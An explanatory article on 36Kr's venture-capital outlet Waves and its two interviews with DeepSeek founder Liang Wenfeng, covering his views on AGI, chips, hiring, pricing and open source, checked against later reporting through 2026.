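# Waves (暗涌), 36Kr's interview outlet, and its conversations with DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng

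## What Waves is and how it interviews founders

Waves (暗涌Waves) is a Chinese publication about venture capital, owned by the Beijing business media company 36Kr. It runs long interviews with founders and investors. Two of them, from May 2023 and July 2024, are with Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek and seldom talks to the press. When DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025, these interviews became the main source abroad on Liang's goals.

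### 36Kr and its venture capital title

36Kr started as a website in 2010, became a separate company in December 2016 and has traded on Nasdaq since 8 November 2019. It made its name by covering start-ups early, and says it published the first articles on the ride-hailing company DiDi and the food-delivery company Ele.me. In *优质内容驱动商业化，企服业务未来“氪”期*, a report for a Chinese brokerage, Zhao (2022) found that about nine-tenths of 36Kr's revenue came from advertising and services to businesses. The proportions may have changed since, but advertisers still matter a good deal. 36Kr's *Form 20-F/A*, the amended annual report for 2025, lists the loss of advertising customers as a main risk and says the shares trade below Nasdaq's one-dollar minimum.

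Besides advertising space, 36Kr offers companies public relations, help with raising money and guidance on going public. It counts more than 200 Chinese investment firms among its clients, including Sequoia Capital, IDG Capital and Source Code Capital. Its corporate clients include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which all build AI models that compete with DeepSeek's.

Waves is one of 36Kr's specialist titles, alongside sister accounts for cars, games and finance. 36Kr's results for the first half of 2025 give a following of 36.57 million for the whole group. According to 36Kr's own pages, Waves turned three in early 2025, so it began in about early 2022. It publishes on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app where publications run their own channels. Yu Lili (于丽丽) wrote both Liang interviews, and Liu Jing (刘旌) edited them. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) introduced Liang to the public on 23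 May 2023, and the second interview followed on 17 July 2024.

The outlet goes by several names in English, which can make one interview look like two or three. The Chinese half of the brand, 暗涌 (*anyong*), roughly means an undercurrent, and some translators use "Undercurrent". Cosmia Nebula, who translated both interviews in full, combined the two halves as "DarkWaves". The American newsletter ChinaTalk uses "Waves", as 36Kr itself does, in *Deepseek*, its annotated translation of the second interview. The website MR Online mistakenly credits its reprint, *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), to a writer called "An Yong", which is the outlet's Chinese name in Roman letters.

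36Kr also uses the Waves name for a yearly conference. The company had published a list of investors and founders under 36 since 2017, and in 2023 it launched the conference for the same group. The ticket page for the June 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, 36Kr's *WAVES新浪潮大会2025* (2025), lists forums, rankings, bands, a street market and camping on the lawn. It traces the name to the French New Wave, the film movement of the late 1950s and 1960s. Yu's introduction to the first Liang interview also ends with a line that Liang's hedge fund had borrowed from the New Wave director François Truffaut: "Be insanely ambitious, and insanely sincere." The 2026 conference took place in Guangzhou in June.

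Waves writes about people whom its owner, 36Kr, also ranks, invites on stage and charges for services. Its journalists therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with founders, and readers should allow for that. A commercial motive is harder to find in Liang's case. The clients that 36Kr names include several of the large companies that DeepSeek had just undercut on price, but not DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. 36Kr did gain prestige from Liang, and its promotional material describes it as the only media organisation in the world to have had two exclusive interviews with DeepSeek's founder.

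### How a Waves interview works

Each of the two pieces opens with a reported essay in which Yu takes a view of the subject, so readers are told what to think of Liang before they reach his first answer. In 2023 Yu is fascinated and slightly incredulous, describing High-Flyer as the oddest entrant in the race to build large AI models and its optimism as "bizarre". By 2024 Yu openly admires Liang, calling him a "techno-idealist" and one of the few people in Chinese technology who put right and wrong ahead of profit and loss.

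The sourcing in these essays is uneven. To show how scarce computing power was in 2023, Yu cites a named outlet, Caijing Eleven, which counted no more than five Chinese companies with over 10,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The evidence about Liang's character is weaker. It comes from anonymous "industry insiders" and, in the second piece, from DeepSeek researchers, who say their boss has a "terrifying ability to learn". They may well be right, but employees who praise their boss to a journalist are not reliable sources.

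Some of the foreign praise in the second essay is also truncated or unsourced. Yu quotes SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, as calling a DeepSeek paper perhaps the best of the year. Cosmia Nebula's translation links to the firm's post and restores the rest of the sentence, which limits the praise to "information and details shared". The translator marked another tribute, from a former OpenAI employee, as unsourced, and could not confirm the Truffaut line either. These problems don't affect what Liang himself said, but they suggest reading the introductions as advocacy with some reporting.

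In each piece, about forty questions and answers follow the essay, grouped under thematic headings. The 2023 interview has four parts, on research, computing power, innovation and "madness". The 2024 interview has five, and three of the headings closely follow Liang's own sentences, including his remark that more investment does not necessarily produce more innovation. Conversations rarely divide so neatly, so Yu and Liu presumably rearranged and trimmed them. Waves did not disclose how long the meetings lasted, what it cut, or whether Liang approved the text before publication. One question describes the double doors of the meeting rooms in DeepSeek's office, which suggests an in-person visit.

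Many of Yu's prompts are objections attributed to other people. Yu says that "many people think" it is too late for start-ups, and that "some people" suspect a hedge fund talks about AI to attract attention to its real business. This lets Yu challenge Liang without being rude, and it works fairly well, because Liang has to answer the sceptics and often gives specifics. When Yu asks whether a large computing cluster is ruinously expensive to run, Liang replies that electricity and maintenance come to about 1% of the hardware's cost each year.

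Because Yu covers venture capital, the questions keep returning to funding, business models, rivals and what would stop a competitor from copying DeepSeek's work. Yu spends less time on ideas about intelligence. In the first interview, Liang conjectures that human thought may basically be a process of language, which would be a reason to expect human-like AI from language models. Yu responds by raising the higher cost of research. In the second, Liang estimates when AI will match people, and the conversation moves straight on to what the market will look like. An interviewer from a scientific magazine would have asked follow-up questions about both, and we would know more about what Liang believes and why.

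An interview like this can establish that a founder said a certain thing in public by a certain date. That record is valuable here because both pieces appeared before DeepSeek became famous worldwide, when Liang could not have tailored his answers to the foreign audience that later read them. For example, anyone can compare his July 2024 promise that DeepSeek would not turn to closed models with the company's later conduct.

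Claims about the inside of the company are harder to check, since Yu printed no accounts, contracts or internal documents. The introduction to the second interview states flatly that DeepSeek, unlike its rivals in the price war, is profitable, but the only support in the piece is Liang's answer that he sets prices slightly above cost. A company can earn a margin on each sale and still lose heavily overall after paying for research and training, and Yu did not ask Liang whether he meant the margin or the overall result. Motives are even harder to check. Liang's statement that curiosity drove him to buy thousands of chips is evidence of how he wished to explain the purchase, and only his behaviour over time can show whether the explanation is complete.

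Chinese law also limits what Waves can publish. 36Kr warns its shareholders that content that breaks the country's rules could damage the business. Outsiders can't tell how much this influenced Yu and Liu, but in their eighty or so prompts they never ask Liang about the Chinese government's AI policy.

Few other Waves interviews with AI founders are easy to find in full, so any account of its method has to rely mainly on its two interviews with Liang. Two well-known interviews with other Chinese founders are not from Waves. Overseas Unicorn published the one with Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, and the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao conducted the one with Yan Junjie of MiniMax.

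### Terms and people

Yu wrote for readers who follow technology investment and explained few of the technical terms. A *large language model* is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, and a computer compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After a vast number of rounds, the program can answer questions, translate and write code. According to Yu, a common rule of thumb in 2023 was that training such a model from scratch took at least 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

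*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. It has no agreed test. Liang calls AGI DeepSeek's ultimate goal and sees language models as a probable step toward it.

Liang uses *open source* to mean that DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and the papers describing its methods. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify a model without DeepSeek's help. "Open weights" is the more precise term, because the company does not release its training data. Most business customers would rather not run a model themselves, so they use the *API*, a paid connection through which their software sends text to the model and receives an answer. Companies price it by the token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens in May 2024, and the second interview opens with the price war that followed.

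Liang grew up in the 1980s in what he calls a fifth-tier city in Guangdong, where his father taught primary school. He studied AI at Zhejiang University and, according to Yu, was already convinced by 2008 that it would change the world. After graduating, he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in one field after another until it worked in finance. Yu adds that a friend who went on to found the drone maker DJI had earlier tried to recruit Liang to build flying machines in Shenzhen. Yu gives no source for either story, and both suit the portrait of an obsessive outsider.

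This led to High-Flyer (幻方), a quantitative hedge fund founded in 2015. It uses mathematical models to find patterns in market data and choose what to buy and sell with its clients' money. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), its assets passed 100 billion yuan in August 2021, roughly 15 billion dollars at the time, making it one of four funds nicknamed the "heavenly kings" in the Chinese trade. ChinaTalk later gave a figure of 8 billion dollars. Yu points out that the founders of nearly all China's other leading quantitative funds had worked at American or European ones, while High-Flyer's team had learned the business in China.

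High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and by 2021 was building a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, which Liang said was far more than its trading needed. In April 2023 it announced that it would make large models, and in May it named the new Hangzhou-based organisation DeepSeek (深度求索). Yu's first interview with Liang, then 38, appeared that month, before DeepSeek had released a model.

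## The May 2023 interview: why a hedge fund set out to build AGI

Waves presented *The Madness of High-Flyer* as Liang's first public interview after more than a decade in business. Yu began by asking why a quantitative fund would want to build large AI models. Liang replied that the new company had no direct connection with finance. Many of High-Flyer's first employees had worked on AI, he said, and AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could try next, so for them the question was how to do it and not why. Yu kept asking why, and Liang answered with plans, guesses and stories about the hedge fund. Readers can now compare many of these answers with what happened.

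### Curiosity and the language conjecture

Liang said research needed more chips and better people than copying did, because it required many experiments and comparisons. A company that only wanted to reproduce an existing model could work from published papers and open code, and would need just a few training runs. DeepSeek would do some of both, reproducing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, while investigating what was still not understood about it.

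Liang first said DeepSeek would not turn "prematurely" to applications, meaning finished products for consumers or particular industries. That left room for them later, but within a few answers he went further and said the company did only research and exploration. He also predicted that by 2024 both large companies and start-ups would have their own language models. The prediction proved correct and helps explain DeepSeek's choice of research, since a company gains little from copying what all its rivals can copy too.

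Liang said his motive was curiosity. He told Yu his conjecture that the essence of human intelligence may be language, and that what feels like thinking may be a person weaving language in the head. If so, a program that masters language might also acquire thought, and human-like AGI could emerge from a large language model. When Yu later asked what excited him most about the project, Liang said it was finding out whether the conjecture was true.

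Many neuroscientists would reject the premise. Briefly's *Is language the same as intelligence?* summarises their objection that human thinking is largely independent of language, so there is little reason to expect language models to become intelligent as they improve. Some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess, which would be hard to explain if thinking consisted of words.

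This is a strong objection to Liang's claim about people but a weaker one to his prediction about machines. *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (Yuan, 2025) argues that language models could lead to AGI even if language is only a tool for communication. Yuan uses sentences about tables and hunger to try to show that text contains much of what people know about handling objects and what they feel, and that a model can build an approximate picture of the world from it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether people think in words, as long as they write down enough of what they think.

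Liang's position had moved in a similar direction by the 2026 investor minutes, a leaked transcript that he has not confirmed. He said there that he saw no limit yet to what larger language models could do, and that models which reason step by step in text had overtaken the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming, but lacked the ability to keep learning. After two months in an office, a new employee can follow the instruction "ask Xiao Wang to come over", but a model needs someone to explain who Wang is and where to find him. Liang expected to close this gap in learning and memory without first giving models sight or a simulation of the physical world. His bet on language models has therefore held up rather well, though we can't tell from anything DeepSeek has built whether human thought is a language process.

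### Ten thousand chips

Liang recalled that High-Flyer built up its computing power gradually, from a single graphics card to 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and then 10,000. A commercial data centre housed the first few hundred but could not meet the needs of a larger system, so the fund built its own server room. Its first supercomputer, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and contained 1,100 GPUs. Two years later High-Flyer put 1 billion yuan, then worth about 155 million dollars, into Firefly II, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s.

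Liang traced the idea to 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals and revived research on neural networks. Techniques had changed many times since, he said, but they still relied on models, data and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 convinced him in 2020 that computing power would have to grow enormously. Even in 2021, he said, most people could not understand why High-Flyer was building Firefly II.

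Firefly II thus matched the 10,000-chip rule of thumb for training a large model. Training on a single chip would take decades or longer, so companies divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to sit together on a fast network because they constantly exchange results. A company with more chips can finish sooner and try more designs. There is no physical threshold at 10,000. In the introduction, Yu puts the entry price at 50 million yuan, plus about 10 million for each training run, but in one of the questions Yu puts it at 300 million dollars, roughly forty times as much.

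DeepSeek's later work suggests that the rule overstated how many chips a single training run needs. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reprints the company's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for V3, its December 2024 model. Ten thousand H800s could do that in under twelve days. The older A100s are slower, but they would probably have needed weeks, not years. However, the figure leaves out all the earlier experiments, and Liang had told Yu that experiments made research expensive, so a reserve of 10,000 chips makes more sense as equipment for a laboratory than as a requirement for training one model.

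High-Flyer, a hedge fund, bought A100 chips before most cloud companies did, even though those companies' business is renting out computers. Liang explained that large companies buy chips when customers ask for them, and that customers' needs were small and scattered until 2022, when developers of self-driving cars emerged who wanted to rent machines for training and could pay. High-Flyer had tested and planned for the A100 early and was among the first buyers in the Asia-Pacific region. The timing proved valuable because the United States barred sales of the chip to China in October 2022.

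Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that High-Flyer had used the rest for wider research, such as whether some concise scheme could describe the entire financial market. A hedge fund that found such a scheme would become very rich, so this example does not separate curiosity from business as clearly as Liang suggested. One outside recollection supports him, though people tend to polish their memories of the famous. Fortune (2025) quotes a business partner who told the Financial Times about meeting a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted to build a 10,000-chip cluster. The partner said Liang could not explain the purpose beyond insisting that it would change the game.

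When Yu called it crazy for a commercial company to fund open-ended research, Liang conceded that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it. He said basic research has a low return, and that OpenAI's early investors hadn't been thinking about returns either. He made his well-known piano comparison later, after Yu called the cluster a money burner. Liang said a family buys a piano because it can afford one and because people in the house are eager to play it. Xinmin Weekly later combined the two answers, which makes the piano comparison sound like his whole case for founding DeepSeek.

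Yu suggested that GPUs lose a fifth of their value each year. Liang thought the loss was smaller. He called Nvidia's cards "hard currency" and said High-Flyer had sold its old ones second-hand without losing much. He said High-Flyer could draw on its research budget for running costs and redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. He did not expect much funding from venture capitalists, who wanted early exits.

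### Hiring for ability and managing little

Liang talked at length in both interviews about how to organise people. In 2023 he said High-Flyer hired for ability over experience, and that people within a year or two of graduation filled most of its core technical posts. He argued that an experienced person will say without thinking how to do a job, while a beginner has to work it out afresh and may find an approach that suits the present situation better.

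His main example came from sales. High-Flyer's two leading salespeople had traded German machinery and written software for a brokerage. They achieved nothing in their first year and began to get results in their second. The fund could wait because it set no performance targets, paid no commission on orders at the start, and judged its sales staff by the contacts and trust they built. Liang said managers should give people important work and leave them alone. He refused to put the company culture in writing because he thought written rules get in the way of innovation. This is a reasonable case for patience, but success in selling a fund is weak evidence that beginners can design AI models.

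DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, provided better evidence. Liang told Yu that its makers were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year and people a few years out of university. None of them had returned from abroad. He said that DeepSeek did not assign roles in advance, and that anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval and recruit interested colleagues.

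He illustrated this with V2's main invention, multi-head latent attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it, and it keeps a record of those words in memory. The new design compresses the record, cutting the memory needed to between 5 and 13% of the usual amount. A young researcher thought of it after surveying how others had modified attention, and DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. Liang called the company "entirely bottom-up", but he acknowledged that management commits resources once an idea looks promising, as it did here.

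Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, checked Liang's claims about talent. They used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of 201 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, including the one on V2. Of these, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point. These findings support Liang's general claim that China could supply the talent, but they seem to contradict what he said about V2. Thirty-one people co-wrote all five papers, and half of the 28 whose careers Zegart and Johnston could trace had spent time at institutions abroad.

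Liang may have meant something narrower, since Chinese speakers usually use "returnee" only for someone who took a degree or a job overseas, and most of the 49 had American ties lasting only a year. But the data also look unreliable. Zegart and Johnston list Liang among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, while Yu describes a purely domestic background. The American institutions they list include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel-cell company. The most likely explanation is that the catalogue has merged different people with the same name. Common names, abbreviations and varying spellings make scholars hard to tell apart, as Zhao and Chen (2025) explain in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* also warns that other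 people's papers can end up in an author's profile. Such mistakes add affiliations, so the true share of authors with foreign experience is probably lower.

The same problem weakens Zegart and Johnston's argument that the team was "not so green after all". They cite a median of 501 citations for the 31 regular authors, against 338 for the researchers listed on OpenAI's o1 report. But they collected the figures in February 2025, when other researchers were already citing DeepSeek's papers, so some of those citations reflect work done at DeepSeek rather than earlier experience. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update, which covers 356 authors, gives a median of 681 for the whole group, up from 249, and attributes the rise partly to the rapid uptake of DeepSeek's own work. The share of authors with purely Chinese careers hardly changed, at 53.5%.

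Liang also said that many of his researchers cared more about research than money. DeepSeek also paid well, according to another Fortune article from January 2025, which reported that its pay was comparable to that of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Liang again gives the fullest later account of daily life inside the company. According to the minutes, DeepSeek still had no performance targets in 2026. Assigned work, such as preparing a new model for release, was ideally to take no more than half of anyone's time, and researchers could spend the rest on whatever they thought important, if there was enough computing power. They seldom worked overtime. Liang argued that people need a relaxed setting to have ideas, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites his earlier remark that a person can concentrate for only six to eight hours a day.

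Other passages in the minutes fit the 2024 description less well. Liang said that half of the core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing examples for models to learn from, because DeepSeek could not afford to buy enough labelled data. He was also introducing departments, some with a strict hierarchy, because much of the work could not progress without them. Some division of labour was already visible in May 2024, two months before Liang told Yu that the company had no separate departments. The V2 paper listed 105 people under research and engineering, 31 under data annotation and 18 under business and compliance. The loose structure he described probably applied mainly to researchers, and even among them it has become harder to maintain as DeepSeek grows.

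### The rule against applications after January 2025

In the 2024 interview, Liang justified the rule as a division of labour in which DeepSeek would supply the basic models and other companies would build products on them. He added, in ChinaTalk's translation, that "nothing stops us" from making applications if needed. So by then the rule was a statement of priorities, closer to the weaker version of 2023.

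Six months later, around the Chinese New Year of January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most popular applications in the world, which Liang told investors was "not in our script". According to the minutes, DeepSeek worked to keep the service running but did not fight ByteDance for users or try to turn the chatbot into an all-purpose "super app". Liang compared such opportunities to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon further on. He said that at one point the company did not even want to keep the users, but they would not go away. ChinaTalk takes this to mean that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products.

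Liang also said that DeepSeek had relatively little computing power in 2025. That shortage, as well as principle, may explain why the company didn't pursue millions of users who pay nothing.

Others built the applications, much as Liang had hoped. Xinmin Weekly reported that by mid-February 2025, local governments in Guangdong, Jiangsu and elsewhere had connected DeepSeek's models to their public services, and Baidu, Tencent and China's three big telecom operators had announced partnerships. ChinaTalk considers much of this a fad, but some of the business customers stayed, and their API fees have become DeepSeek's largest source of revenue.

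In the minutes, Liang called both the chatbot and the API by-products of the work on AGI. He said a few people could maintain the API without sales staff or customer service. He had also stayed out of video generation, which he considered a good business with no bearing on intelligence.

Liang was willing to build one kind of application, general-purpose agents that carry out tasks on their own. When asked whether DeepSeek would follow the American company Anthropic into products for finance and law, he said it should build these agents first, starting with one that writes software. Customers would pay for that, but he first wanted the models to help DeepSeek's own researchers build the next version faster.

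## The July 2024 interview: open source, chips and Chinese innovation

The second interview took place two months after DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. According to Yu, the model's price of 1 yuan per million tokens was roughly a seventh of the cost of running Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Rivals cut their prices within days of the release.

### DeepSeek-V2 and the price war

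Liang told Yu that DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war and had become a "catfish" by accident. Chinese business writers use the word for a newcomer that stirs up complacent rivals. He said DeepSeek had set its price by working out its costs and adding a small profit. Zhipu AI responded after five days, but Liang pointed out that it had only cut the price of an entry-level model. He considered ByteDance the first real follower, because it matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model. Other large companies then joined in. Liang believed that their costs were much higher than DeepSeek's and that they were selling at a loss, as Chinese internet companies had often done to win users.

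DeepSeek's costs were low partly because of multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's record of earlier tokens. For each earlier token, the model needs two lists of numbers. The *key* helps determine how relevant the token is, and the *value* holds the information the model takes from it. The computer stores these lists because recalculating them for each new token would waste time. An ordinary model processes earlier tokens in many parallel ways, called heads, and stores separate keys and values for each head in each layer of the network. In a long conversation, this record can fill much of a chip's memory.

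V2 instead stores one short list per token in each layer, plus a few numbers that mark the token's position. During training, the model learns a table of multipliers that compresses the token's data into this list, and other tables that rebuild every head's keys and values from it. Little information is lost because the heads' keys and values overlap a good deal.

A chip that serves many customers has to hold all their records at once and read them again for every new token. If each record is a tenth as large, memory that held ten long conversations can hold about a hundred. The chip costs the same per hour but produces more tokens, so each token costs less. V2 also divides much of its network into "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token, which reduces calculation.

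Most Chinese companies were copying Llama's design. Liang thought this was reasonable for anyone who wanted to launch an application quickly, but he estimated that Llama was two generations behind the best foreign models in efficiency. DeepSeek wanted to reach AGI with limited resources, so it needed a design that got more out of each chip.

He also predicted that only two or three of the six other Chinese start-ups building large models would survive, because all of them were burning money. That now looks too pessimistic. Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong by October 2026, Moonshot AI had reached a valuation of about 50 billion dollars, and StepFun was still releasing models, according to *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (Kong, 2026), an article for China Entrepreneur magazine.

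### The 2026 investor minutes

Much of the evidence on Liang's later views about prices, money and chips comes from the 2026 investor minutes, a PDF of which spread online in late July 2026. They appear to record a meeting of about four hours, in which Liang gave a long talk and then took investors' questions. The meeting probably took place in May or June, during DeepSeek's first outside funding round, because Liang mentions a model release at the end of April and expects another at the end of June. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in May.

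One circulating copy carries a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text. The text reads like an automatic transcript, with garbled names and sentences that break off. Some details match the public record. For example, DeepSeek's list of releases dates the preview of its V4 model to 24 April. In the text, a moderator asks the audience not to pass on figures, especially the number of chips. According to ChinaTalk, the leak reportedly made Liang so angry that he paused a new funding round and postponed plans to list the company. The minutes are probably a rough record of a real meeting, and their general arguments are more reliable than their exact numbers.

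In 2024 Liang said DeepSeek neither subsidised its customers nor made exorbitant profits. In the minutes he still called his profit reasonable, but he defined that as enough to recover the cost of new equipment in ten months. Since companies usually spread the cost of a server over three to five years, this is a large margin, which Liang put at about six times. Someone in the audience objected that it was too high. Liang agreed that he could cut prices further, but he thought customers would then use hardly any more tokens. He also said doubling the price would nearly double DeepSeek's revenue, so he was charging much less than customers would pay.

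Even so, the company as a whole was apparently still losing money. Liang told the investors that its cash flow might break even once annual revenue reached about $1 billion. Kong says revenue had reached that level by October. Yu's unqualified statement in 2024 that DeepSeek was profitable therefore probably applied only to the API.

### Originality and the fourfold gap

People in the industry often said that Chinese AI was a year or two behind American AI. Liang told Yu that the real gap was between originality and imitation. An imitator can work faster, but it has to wait for someone else to finish first, so it always remains a follower.

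Liang blamed habit, saying that for thirty years Chinese companies had treated Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as something that fell from the sky. They could lie at home for 18 months, he said, and better hardware would arrive. They were now treating the scaling law, the finding that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, in the same way. He said a largely Western community of engineers had worked for generations to produce this progress, and he thought China was now rich enough to contribute.

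Liang used Nvidia to show why this mattered for business. He argued that its lead came from a community of companies and researchers who could see the next generation of technology coming. Chinese chipmakers, he said, struggled because they heard about it second-hand. He concluded that some Chinese companies had to work at the frontier so that others around them could learn what was coming.

Yu objected that few companies could afford to. Liang replied that ByteDance and Tencent earned large profits by global standards. He thought China had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to innovate. Spending more did not always produce more innovation, he said, or the big companies would already have all of it.

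This shows that money alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies had enough of it. By 2026 Liang was arguing almost the opposite. According to the minutes, he told investors that resources were the only real gap with the United States. American companies had more chips and capital, and he attributed even the difference in talent to computing power, because Chinese researchers could run fewer experiments. The investors' money would buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But the largest American models had also become far more expensive to train, so he may have changed his mind.

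In 2024 Liang also estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their structure and training methods were weaker. They also learned less from their data, so they needed twice as much of it, which doubled the computing power again. Together, these factors meant that training took four times as much computing power, since the models had to process twice as many tokens and use twice as much computing power on each.

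The calculation holds only if the two weaknesses are independent. A better structure may also help a model learn more from each token, in which case Liang counted part of the gap twice. He offered no measurements, so the fourfold gap is best read as an informed guess.

In the minutes, Liang described DeepSeek as one to two years behind the United States while using a twentieth of the computing power. Matching a result takes much less computing power a year or two later, when others have shown that it is possible and published some of the methods, so his figure doesn't mean the fourfold gap had become a twentyfold lead. His new aim was to cut the delay to three to six months, still with a fraction of the American computing power.

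### The case for open source

Yu pointed out that DeepSeek was a business, not a public research institute. If it published latent attention, competitors would soon copy it, and the company would have spent months developing an advantage that everyone shared.

Liang replied that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast. Even OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed could not stop others from catching up, he said. He said DeepSeek's lasting value was in its team, which gains experience with each project and learns how to innovate together. In the Chinese text, he says the company loses nothing by publishing. Engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and a company that gives its work away attracts people who value this. He later added that technology has no secrets, but copying it takes time and money. For example, a competitor could study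 Nvidia's chips and still need years to build a team that could catch up with the next generation.

The weak point in this argument is that researchers can leave. Jinrongjie's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) names three important researchers whom rivals hired away. Luo Fuli, who had worked on V3, went to Xiaomi. Guo Daya, who had worked on the reasoning model R1, went to ByteDance for a package of nearly 100 million yuan. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first language model, joined Tencent. A rival that can read DeepSeek's papers and hire the researchers who wrote them gets much of the experience Liang was relying on.

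Liang seems to have recognised this. According to the minutes, he called a stable team the company's only core interest and its greatest risk. He said that fewer people had left than at other companies, and that the new funding had reduced the risk because staff now held valuable share options. This was partly a shift from his suggestion in 2024 that the hardest problems were what attracted the best people.

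Open weights create another commercial problem, because any cloud company can run DeepSeek's models and sell access to them. Liang told investors that this would not hurt him as long as he accepted a moderate profit. DeepSeek runs its models so cheaply that outside hosts could not make money at its prices, but he said they would undercut him if he wanted a hundredfold profit. He also expected AI to account for perhaps a tenth of the world economy, and thought that any company trying to keep all of that would lose to one that accepted less.

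This is a more convincing business case than the one he gave Yu, but it depends on DeepSeek remaining the cheapest host. In October 2026 the company published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models at scale. Kong says the release surprised the industry. It fits Liang's statement in the minutes that he wanted others to run the models well, but it also gives competitors part of the cost advantage that was supposed to protect him.

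Yu had asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done. "We will not change to closed source," Liang answered in ChinaTalk's translation. So far, DeepSeek has kept that promise. ChinaTalk noted in the summer of 2026 that DeepSeek had released every model since R1, in January 2025, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software with almost no conditions. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) includes the October update of V4.1 Flash among the latest open models.

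But the promise has become more conditional. In the minutes, Liang said only that DeepSeek's strongest model would "probably" be open too. On 3 December 2026 the company published a policy on the risks of its models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek still intends to release weights, mostly under the MIT licence, but it will now approve each release separately from the online service. It will compare the model with the strongest one already available to download and with the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the policy allows for restrictions. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a future model while keeping its weights private, which is what most people mean by closed source.

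The Chinese government may also have a say. Brand and Lambert report that the Ministry of Commerce has proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad. The draft would automatically approve open-source technology, but a later version could remove that provision.

### Two funding rounds in 2026

Yu had seen press reports that High-Flyer might spin off DeepSeek and list it on a stock exchange. Liang said he had no plans to raise money "in the short term", and that the problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Zhao reported in July 2026 that Liang had turned investors away because he feared they would interfere with strategy and push for early revenue and a listing.

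DeepSeek did not open its first outside funding round until April 2026, 21 months after the interview, so the statement was accurate. The round closed in late June at about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.6 billion). Kong reports that Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates 5 billion.

The terms guarded against the interference he had feared. According to Jinrongjie, all the outside investors except a state AI fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they received no votes in DeepSeek. Zhao adds that investors cannot sell their shares for five years. Few founders could impose such terms, which make it more plausible that he had refused money to keep control.

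A second round followed almost at once, despite the reported pause after the leak. In October, *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that the company had raised its target twice. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* used company registration records to identify the investors, who included Tencent, CATL and China Mobile. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount. Earlier reports put it at 105.5 billion yuan, which fits the records fairly well, since the investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of a company that Yicai values at 615.5 billion yuan.

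DeepSeek is also preparing to list. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of 9 September that the company had chosen CITIC Securities as its bank. Jinrongjie's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) added that CITIC was examining the business but had not yet signed a formal agreement to prepare it for listing. Kong reports that DeepSeek plans to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. No filing had become public by early December.

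Liang's claim that money was never the problem has held up less well than his claim about short-term plans. He repeated it in the minutes, but also said that Chinese companies invested far less than American ones and that even the entire first funding round would not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones. Shares with a market price also helped him keep his staff.

### Chips as the real constraint

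Liang's remark about the chip ban was later often quoted in foreign policy debates. When he made it, DeepSeek still had the A100s that High-Flyer had bought before the ban.

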